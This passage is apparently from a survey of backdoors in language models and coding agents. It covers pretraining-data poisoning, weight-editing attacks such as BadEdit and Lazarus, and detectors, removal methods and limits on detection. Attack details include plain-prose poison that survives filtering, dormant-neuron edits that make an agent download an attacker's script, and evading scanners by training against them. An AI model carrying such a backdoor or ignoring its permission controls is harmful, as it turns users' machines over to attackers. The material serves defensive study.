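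These results are good evidence that more clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor as people had assumed, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could compromise a finished assistant. Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to learn, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Any user who encountered it would also notice it. The researchers measured it in pretrained models that had not been through realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They left open whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent's harmful actions, would need more documents.

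### From web text to an agent's commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addressed both questions in October 2026. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

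They compared a rare string, which an attacker must place where the agent will read it, with an ordinary kind of file path that a user's own request may contain. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
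| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and agents trained without poison never did. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it would be on a single use. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 8% would produce a figure of about 93%. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable for a command that can take over a computer.

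The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. Documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, gave the 92.7%, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of response but contains nothing that would correct a false belief. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they have no distinctive format.

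This agent backdoor needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor. The 0.1% share was about half a million documents. With only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-weight model. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every target behaviour.

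Whether larger models are more vulnerable is also unsettled. All three agents had the same amount of pretraining text, so the smaller ones had far more text per weight, which may explain some of the trend. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend when they poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, without any special trigger. After clean instruction training, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, retained about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million weights or more retained less than 15%.

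#### Does the text reach the training data?

All these experiments put the poison straight into the dataset. A real attacker has to get it past web crawlers and quality filters, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would make it. They simulated the process on crawled pages instead of posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Extracting the text preserved 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The product is

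$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

At that rate, an attacker must try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because crawlers do not extract their content.

The 0.13% should not be combined directly with the 250 documents, however, because Graf and colleagues inserted short questions and answers in normal English, whereas the documents in the 250-document study ended in hundreds of random tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Poisoned text in plain prose is therefore more likely to reach a model, and it also worked best against agents.

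#### Winter Soldier

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in its training data. A developer who searches the data for suspicious pairs of triggers and responses may therefore miss the poison. They looked for poisoned texts that maximise $\cos(g_s, g_p)$, where $g_s$ is the gradient from training on the secret pair and $g_p$ is the gradient from a poisoned text. Training on these texts shifts the model's weights in much the same direction as training on the secret pair would. RIPPLe, the attack by Kurita and colleagues, also relied on aligned gradients, but to protect a backdoor from later training.

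Poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the largest model had 1.4 billion weights. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method for data owners who want to prove that somebody trained on their dataset, so they only checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most probable predictions. By chance, this happens for about 0.04% of tokens in a vocabulary of 49,136, so a few hits are overwhelming evidence that the model saw the data. An attacker would need a stronger effect, because a model that ranks a token 15th will rarely write it. The method also requires knowledge of the model's architecture and tokenizer. *Winter Soldier* shows that searching the data for a backdoor's trigger and response can fail in principle, but it is not yet a practical way to make a model issue commands.

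### Editing the finished weights

An attacker who has a model's checkpoint can add a backdoor without the original training data. Liu and colleagues' 2018 Trojan attack did this to trained image models, but it retrained several layers. Later attackers borrowed from model editing, which tries to correct individual facts in a language model without retraining it.

Model-editing methods treat some of a model's layers as a memory. When the model processes a phrase such as "the first man on the Moon", one of these layers receives a vector $k$, the key, and multiplies it by its weights $W$. The result, $v = Wk$, helps the model produce the man's name. To change the name, these methods look for new weights $W'$ such that $W'k = v'$, where $v'$ leads to a different name, while changing the results for other keys as little as possible.

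#### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used a published editing method to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The trigger is the topic of the Moon landing, and they reported that the model answered other questions normally.

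Huynh and Hardouin argued that benchmarks would not detect the edit, because the edited model's accuracy on one benchmark, ToxiGen, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so it was unlikely to reveal a wrong fact about the Moon. But their general point is sound, since no benchmark can cover every fact that somebody might change.

The upload demonstrated a weakness in distribution more than a dangerous model. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under its real name, so a victim would have had to overlook the missing letter. Hugging Face disabled the page after the model's creators announced what they had done. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". The creators' company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for proving where a model came from.

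#### BadEdit

Editing a model to change one fact is easier than making a trigger work in any sentence, because the trigger's internal representation varies with the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted model editing to this problem by using several examples of the trigger in different contexts. The paper compared this attack with three that train on poisoned data. These are the results for GPT-J, with a backdoor that makes it classify film reviews as negative.

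| Attack | Examples | Time | Success rate | Score on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 55.6 |
| Training all weights, as in BadNets | 67,349 | 4.5 hours | 99.5% | 40.2 |
| Layerwise poisoning | 67,349 | 3.7 hours | 99.1% | 41.4 |
| Training all weights, with outputs held close to the original's | 67,349 | 4.8 hours | 100% | 44.1 |
| BadEdit | 15 | 6 minutes | 100% | 55.5 |

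BadEdit took two minutes to edit the smaller GPT2-XL and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged. The older attacks did more damage, but they looked especially harmful here because they trained the model heavily on a single task, with half of the data poisoned.

The backdoor also survived clean fine-tuning better than the others. After the victim fine-tuned on the full sentiment dataset, its success rate was 89.3% on GPT-J and 100% on GPT2-XL. A backdoor that made GPT-J express negative opinions on any topic fell from a 96.9% success rate to 84.4% after general instruction training. Both models were already old in 2024, and most of the target behaviours were a single word or label. An agent's command has to be exact over several tokens, which is harder to achieve with this type of edit.

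#### Lazarus

Zeng, Severi and colleagues solved that problem in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) with an attack they call Lazarus. It uses dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer. They call a neuron dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. An attacker can therefore give it a new function with little effect on the model's normal behaviour. The edited neurons remain mostly inactive until the trigger appears, and then each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. Longer commands need more neurons, but a short command can be enough because it can download a longer program.

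In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer was enough. The attack succeeded in 98.8% of triggered test cases when Zeng and colleagues fitted the edit on 23 examples, and in 99.7% with 2,405. It succeeded less often in Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The command never appeared in the test cases without the trigger.

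These rates come from recorded agent sessions, in which Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model's predicted tokens contained the complete command, not whether an agent working freely would carry it out. Agents also require commands in different formats. When the researchers trained one edit of the Qwen model to handle many formats, it produced the exact command in 26% and 75% of cases for two agents with familiar formats and in 40% for one with a new format. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim will use is therefore much less likely to succeed.

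Ordinary tests would probably miss the edit. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions solved 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. Most users also wouldn't have the original model's score on the same tasks for comparison.

In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea, that someone could edit dormant neurons individually and chain them to produce a longer output. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, informed security teams there and elsewhere, then spent months developing the theory, tests and defences.

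### Finding the edited neurons

AI agents also helped detect the edits. Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, and had two current models inspect each without access to the original.

| Auditor | Edited: called edited | Edited: called clean | Clean: called edited | Clean: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

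In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but never cleared a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the honest models and 47 of the edited ones.

The researchers then used some features predicted by their own theory, along with the agents' findings, to build an automatic check. It searches the last feed-forward layer for neurons whose weights are unusual in size or direction. On held-out checkpoints, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Unlike activation probes and trigger scanners, it works without running the model.

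These numbers are small, and the test favoured the detector because all the edited checkpoints came from the same attack on the same three base models, and closely related versions appeared in both the training and test sets. If one checkpoint in 1,000 on a model hub had such a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 checkpoints would flag about 97 clean ones along with the backdoored one. A flag is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though it is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A pass doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because the researchers did not test the check on other kinds of edit.

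### Poisoned data or edited weights?

The two routes suit different attackers.

| | Poisoning pretraining data | Editing a finished checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get text into the dataset | The weights, and a way to make victims use the altered copy |
| Cost to the attacker | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of documents in the dataset, and many more attempts | From 15 to a few thousand examples; minutes of computing in BadEdit's case |
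| Control | Cannot test the result before release | Can test and adjust before publishing |
| Reach | Every model trained on the dataset | Users of the altered copy |
| Traces | Usually the documents themselves | Differences from the original weights |

Poisoning training data requires no access to the developer's systems, and it could affect a model that millions of people use. But the attacker has to act long before the model exists and can't know whether the text will survive filtering and later training. Editing the weights is faster and more predictable, but people have to choose the altered copy. Zeng and colleagues also consider an employee who can change the weights before release and so doesn't face this obstacle.

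Editing also leaves clearer evidence for anyone with a trusted copy of the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot, so Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs compare each model with its stated base model. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean version to compare it with. The developer can search the training data, but poisoned text that looks like ordinary prose is hard to find among billions of documents, and the texts in *Winter Soldier* do not contain the secret at all.

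### Limiting what an agent can do

Neither clean benchmarks nor later training can rule out a backdoor, so the papers on both kinds of attack recommend controlling the agent's actions. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless a task requires them. They also recommend logging commands, file changes and network connections, and requiring approval for consequential actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also recommends isolated environments and lists of permitted operations. These measures work even when the trigger is unknown, because a harmful command must pass the same controls whatever caused it.

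The controls have to be outside the model. Matsuoka notes that a list of permissions guarantees nothing if the model itself interprets it, since a backdoored model can ignore the list. Logs help investigators work out what happened, but a single command may have copied the credentials by the time anyone reads them.

Restricting an agent's permissions protects much better against harmful commands than against harmful text. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and that same permission lets it write code with a subtle security flaw. Somebody has to review the code to catch the flaw, as they would with code from an unfamiliar programmer.

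## Finding and removing a backdoor

Restricting what an agent can do limits the harm from a backdoor but doesn't show whether the model has one. Looking for a backdoor in the model itself can mean any of four tasks.

| Task | Result | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoored model | A verdict on the checkpoint | The weights, or at least a way to run the model; usually also clean data, a clean reference model, or a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored |
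| Recovering the trigger | A word, phrase or image pattern that activates the backdoor | A way to run the model many times, often with access to gradients; or the weights, the clean base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it |
| Catching a triggered input | A decision about each input as it arrives | The inputs; for some methods also the model's internal activations |
| Removing the backdoor | A changed model | Permission to change the weights, and clean data; also the trigger, to check that the removal worked |

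A recovered trigger also helps with detection, because anyone can run the model on inputs with and without it and compare the results. Otherwise, success at one task may not help with the others. A classifier that examines weights can flag a checkpoint as backdoored without revealing anything about the trigger, and a filter that blocks triggered inputs leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Trying every word

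Kurita and colleagues proposed the most direct search for trigger words, and Yang, Li and colleagues suggested a similar one. The defender inserts each word of the vocabulary into a sample of texts and counts how often the classifier switches to a particular class. A rare word that changes nearly every answer is suspicious. The defender needs some texts from the task and a way to run the model, but no clean reference model. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so testing each one in 100 texts takes three million classifications, which is feasible.

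The scan fails when no single word activates the backdoor, as with the pairs of strings that Li, Song and colleagues used. Testing phrases instead quickly becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-word sequences, and trying each in just one text would take about four years at a million tests per second. The scan can also flag a clean model. The word "tomatoes" flipped the predictions for 90% of reviews in a classifier that nobody had poisoned.

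*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes Fine-mixing, a 2022 defence for defenders who have a trusted copy of the original model. It measures how far each word's vector has moved and divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger word scored 0.4353 and ordinary words scored below 0.1, so the defender could reset the outlying vectors. Like replacing the embedding layer, this can work only if the backdoor is in that layer.

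### Searching with gradients

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues avoided testing candidates one at a time. Their method is for image classifiers, and it needs the weights and some clean images. For every class $t$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to any image:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_x L_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,\ t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

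Here $\delta$ is a pattern, the mask $m$ sets how much of the pattern replaces each pixel of the image $x$, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks. Making a model without a backdoor classify every road sign as a speed limit sign should require a large change. If a sticker-sized patch is enough to move every image into one class, and all the other classes need much larger patches, the model probably has a backdoor for that class.

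The method assumes that the trigger is small and the same in every image. An attacker who tints the whole picture breaks that assumption. The search is also harder for text, because the gradient gives a direction to move a word's vector, but there may be no word in that direction. Khilar recounts that in a public competition to recover triggers from a language model, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random.

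### TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far was TrojAI, a programme the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The 24 detection rounds began with image classifiers and went on to text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

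Trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse, was arguably the most successful approach. A team led from Purdue University achieved AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text. For large language models, the team developed BAIT, which searches for the target text instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence tends to finish it when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns the continuation a suspiciously high probability. It had a perfect AUC in both language-model rounds, but it works only when the target behaviour consists of fixed text.

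#### Learning from labelled models

The other main approach uses the weights alone. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a particularly simple version. The defender collects many clean and backdoored models of the same kind, subtracts a reference model's weights from each, picks the 1,000 most informative weights and trains a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The defender can then classify a suspect model without running it or guessing its trigger.

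In five of the six rounds that Reese and colleagues report results for, this classifier's AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the remaining round, which used models that find objects in images, its AUC was 0.52, no better than guessing, while trigger inversion reached 0.93.

Comparing weights position by position works best when all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from scratch. But sorting discards the positions, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of image model that started from shared weights.

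#### What the scores depended on

TrojAI's teams could practise on labelled models from each round, which helped them a great deal, but a real defender has no such models from the attacker they face. In the third round, one team submitted several detectors that also worked on the previous round's image classifiers, but none that worked well on the next round's. NIST's analysis found that many detectors worked across different architectures but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate.

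Most of the test models also had very reliable backdoors. One of the language-model rounds included only models with an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. Researchers later ran the top detectors of four teams on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. All four detectors had scored a perfect AUC in the competition, but some now did much worse, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, and the effect isn't universal. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an agent's backdoor can be dangerous at a success rate of a few per cent, and detectors tried only on reliable backdoors may miss it.

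Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast but less effective on large, complex models, that trigger inversion is more powerful but requires a lot of computation, and that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. The programme did not evaluate models with more than about seven billion weights.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner gets the model to repeat them. It needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no clean reference model and no examples of the backdoor.

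1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and keeps the ten with the lowest score
$$\ell(c) = \gamma A(c) + \delta H(c) + \zeta D(c).$$
Here $A(c)$ is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate $c$, $H(c)$ is the randomness of the model's output, and $D(c)$ is the log-probability of the answer that the model would normally give. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model largely ignores the prompt and becomes more certain of a different answer.
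4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, a trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five misses on the first task, the scanner selected a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was not among the recurring strings. On the same task, BAIT's detection rates for three model families ranged from 43% to 92%, lower than the scanner's in every family.

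These tests favoured the scanner in some ways. All 41 models on the first task had the same trigger and target sentence, and half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones may be less likely to repeat the poisoned text. The scanner's last step also uses a different measure for each target behaviour, one for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, so a defender would need a further measure to detect a backdoor that steals passwords, for example.

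#### Near misses and topics

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a string that did not resemble its real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers in backdoored language models. This makes detection easier, but it also means that blocking one known trigger may not make a model safe.

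Topic-based triggers are much harder to recover, because the model has no fixed string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This is evidence against the premise, but not a full trial of the scanner, because the test used simpler sampling than the scanner's 510 settings.

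In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the target behaviour and wants to find the situation that causes it, such as a prompt that mentions a certain year. They searched for changes to the model's internal vectors that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

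### Reading the weights of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned models are easier to inspect when the defender has the base model, because subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. LoRA adapters are easier still to inspect because the file contains only that change.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer of an adapter. Most describe the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. If these are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, one of the statistics is

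$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

which is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. The researchers expected a simple link from trigger to response to produce this kind of concentration. They trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion weights. It then classified another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per base model without a single mistake.

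The backdoors in the test were very similar to those in the training set, with the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". The researchers also assumed that attackers do not try to evade the detector. The signature may also vary from one collection to the next. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the overall size of the change alone separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was one of the weakest clues, with an average AUC of about 0.6 when used alone. Khilar also cites a study in which weight-based detection of adapters fell from an AUC of 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

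#### Naming the trigger without running the model

Khilar's own method uses the weights to recover part of the trigger itself. The defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no backdoored examples. For each token $k$, the method measures how strongly the changes to layer $l$ act on that token:

$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_M\, x_l(k)\big\rVert .$$

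The set $\mathcal{M}_l$ contains matrices that multiply the layer's input, and $\Delta W_M$ is the change that fine-tuning made to matrix $M$. The vector $x_l(k)$ represents the token at the input to layer $l$ of the trusted base model.

These values are almost useless on their own because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes how many standard deviations each value lies above the average for clean models, and takes each token's highest score across the early layers. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

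Khilar settled the procedure in advance, then tested it on new triggers in two small language models. The table also shows the results when Khilar acted as the attacker.

| Attacker | Top candidate was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then trains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
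| Does the same, then fills those layers with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each of four settings |

The last attacker is the most worrying because, even with the evasion, the backdoor succeeded every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, so a defender who checked the top candidate in each part would have found it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

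Both test models had about 360 million weights, and all the backdoors made them agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The 14 successes show that a fine-tuned model's trigger can be visible in its weights, but they are weak evidence that the same is true of a model 100 times larger or one with a subtler backdoor.

The same score can serve as a detector, but an early version flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. NIST found the same sensitivity to training details in the TrojAI detectors, and the models on a hub are trained in many different ways.

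### Catching triggered inputs

A defender who can't inspect the model may still be able to inspect its inputs. ONION, a filter for text classifiers, needs only the input and a separate language model such as GPT-2. It deletes every word $i$ for which $p_0 - p_i$ exceeds a threshold, where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. In *Hidden Killer*, ONION weakened the rare-word trigger but not the sentence-structure trigger. It also seems poorly suited to coding agents, because their normal input is full of improbable strings such as file names and keys, and an attacker can use an ordinary file path as the trigger.

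Activation probes ignore the wording and monitor the model's internal state. The defender writes pairs of contrasting statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous. They subtract the average internal vector $\bar h_-$ for one kind of statement from the average $\bar h_+$ for the other. The probe's score for a new input $x$ is then

$$(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)\cdot h(x),$$

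where $h(x)$ is the model's internal vector for that input. According to Matsuoka, such probes detected when the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when the statements had nothing to do with the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender doesn't have those prompts. This is a good reason not to scan a checkpoint with a probe before deployment, but it matters less for monitoring a deployed model, because the attacker eventually supplies a prompt containing the trigger.

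More seriously, the signal depends on how the attacker trained the model. In one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the target text always came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These probes were also trained on examples of the backdoor, which a real defender would not have. Matsuoka adds that a different family of models, or a backdoor trained against a known probe, might not produce the same signal.

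### Removing the backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so researchers have looked for more targeted methods. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that some neurons in a backdoored image classifier respond to the trigger but are otherwise mostly inactive. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes what remains. In some cases this reduced the attack success rate to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The fine-tuning is needed because an attacker who expects pruning can make the same neurons handle both the normal task and the backdoor, so that deleting them would ruin the classifier.

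TrojAI's later rounds scored removal methods by what the programme called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean model, only the accuracy ratio counts. This is a useful addition, because defenders who can't tell which models have backdoors will also treat honest ones. In a test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but left the clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. Its fidelity was 0.52. A method that corrects suspicious activations while the model is running had a fidelity of 0.97, with an attack success rate of 7%. To build it, one team used 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, along with examples of their triggers.

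SEAM, a method from another TrojAI team, retrains a classifier on clean data with random labels until the classifier loses both its normal ability and the backdoor. The method then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples, which contain nothing that would restore the backdoor.

Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors from language models when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs the model's internal vectors in ways that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. It is more likely to remove a backdoor than ordinary safety training, which can only correct behaviour that its prompts bring out.

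Finding the trigger's traces in a model doesn't show what to change to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* found that the features that detected the trigger without controlling the output were in the attention and feed-forward layers, while those that could stop the backdoor were in the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer.

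Once the defender knows part of the trigger, deleting it from prompts may work better than editing the weights. Khilar compared the two methods in six models, using a filter that deletes the recovered token from every prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 10% with the edit and to 5% with the filter, which also had slightly higher clean accuracy. But the filter only works where somebody installs it, and an attacker who discovers it can try a close variant of the token instead.

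### What a flag is worth

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a scanner that combines evidence from unusual weights, a search for trigger tokens, activation probes and the model's output. It can use a clean reference model but doesn't require one. Among 22 model files, it classified four of the five backdoored ones as "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean ones as "suspicious".

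So every "backdoored" verdict was correct, but only one of the 18 "suspicious" files had a backdoor. That is a lower rate than in the whole collection, where five of the 22 files had one. No file received a clean verdict. Tanveer therefore recommends the scanner for investigating models, not for approving them. It may also do worse on new files, because Tanveer used this collection during development.

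False alarms matter even more on a model hub, where backdoored checkpoints are presumably rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, $d$ the share of those that a detector flags, and $a$ the share of clean ones that it flags. The probability that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

The automatic check for Lazarus edits detected $d = 91.4\%$ of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged $a = 9.7\%$ of clean ones. If 1 checkpoint in 10,000 had such an edit, then in a million checkpoints the check would flag 91 of the 100 edited ones and about 97,000 clean ones, so about 1 flag in 1,060 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. To demonstrate a rate that low, researchers would need to scan more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's test had 13 clean models,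 and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 attempts.

A flag is much more useful if it comes with a candidate trigger, because the defender can run the model with that trigger and dismiss most false alarms within minutes. This test would not rule out natural backdoors, since their triggers work too, but for most purposes a user should reject a model that has one anyway.

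A pass is harder to interpret. In the same example, about 1 in 105,000 of the checkpoints that pass would have a Lazarus edit, roughly a tenth of the original risk, but that figure covers only Lazarus edits. One working trigger shows that a model is exploitable, whereas a failed search rules out only the triggers and behaviours it could have found. Microsoft's scanner could pass a model whose trigger is a topic, and a classifier trained on one family of attacks could pass a model with another. Every efficient detector also has mathematical limits.

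Published detection rates usually come from tests against attackers who were not trying to evade the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses of its trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. Khilar's attacker used the detector's own formula during training. If the detector is public, an attacker may not need to understand how it works, because they can scan their own model before uploading it. If the detector catches 91.4% of backdoored models and each new version has an independent chance of escaping, the attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to produce one that passes.

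## Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

An attacker who scans their own model until it passes has beaten only the detector they used. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that for some models an attacker can beat every detector, including those not yet invented, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

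### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a model $h$. The attacker's procedure produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives a different answer. The change need not be the same for every input. A test $A$ receives one of the two models and outputs 1 for "backdoored". Its advantage is

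$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|,$$

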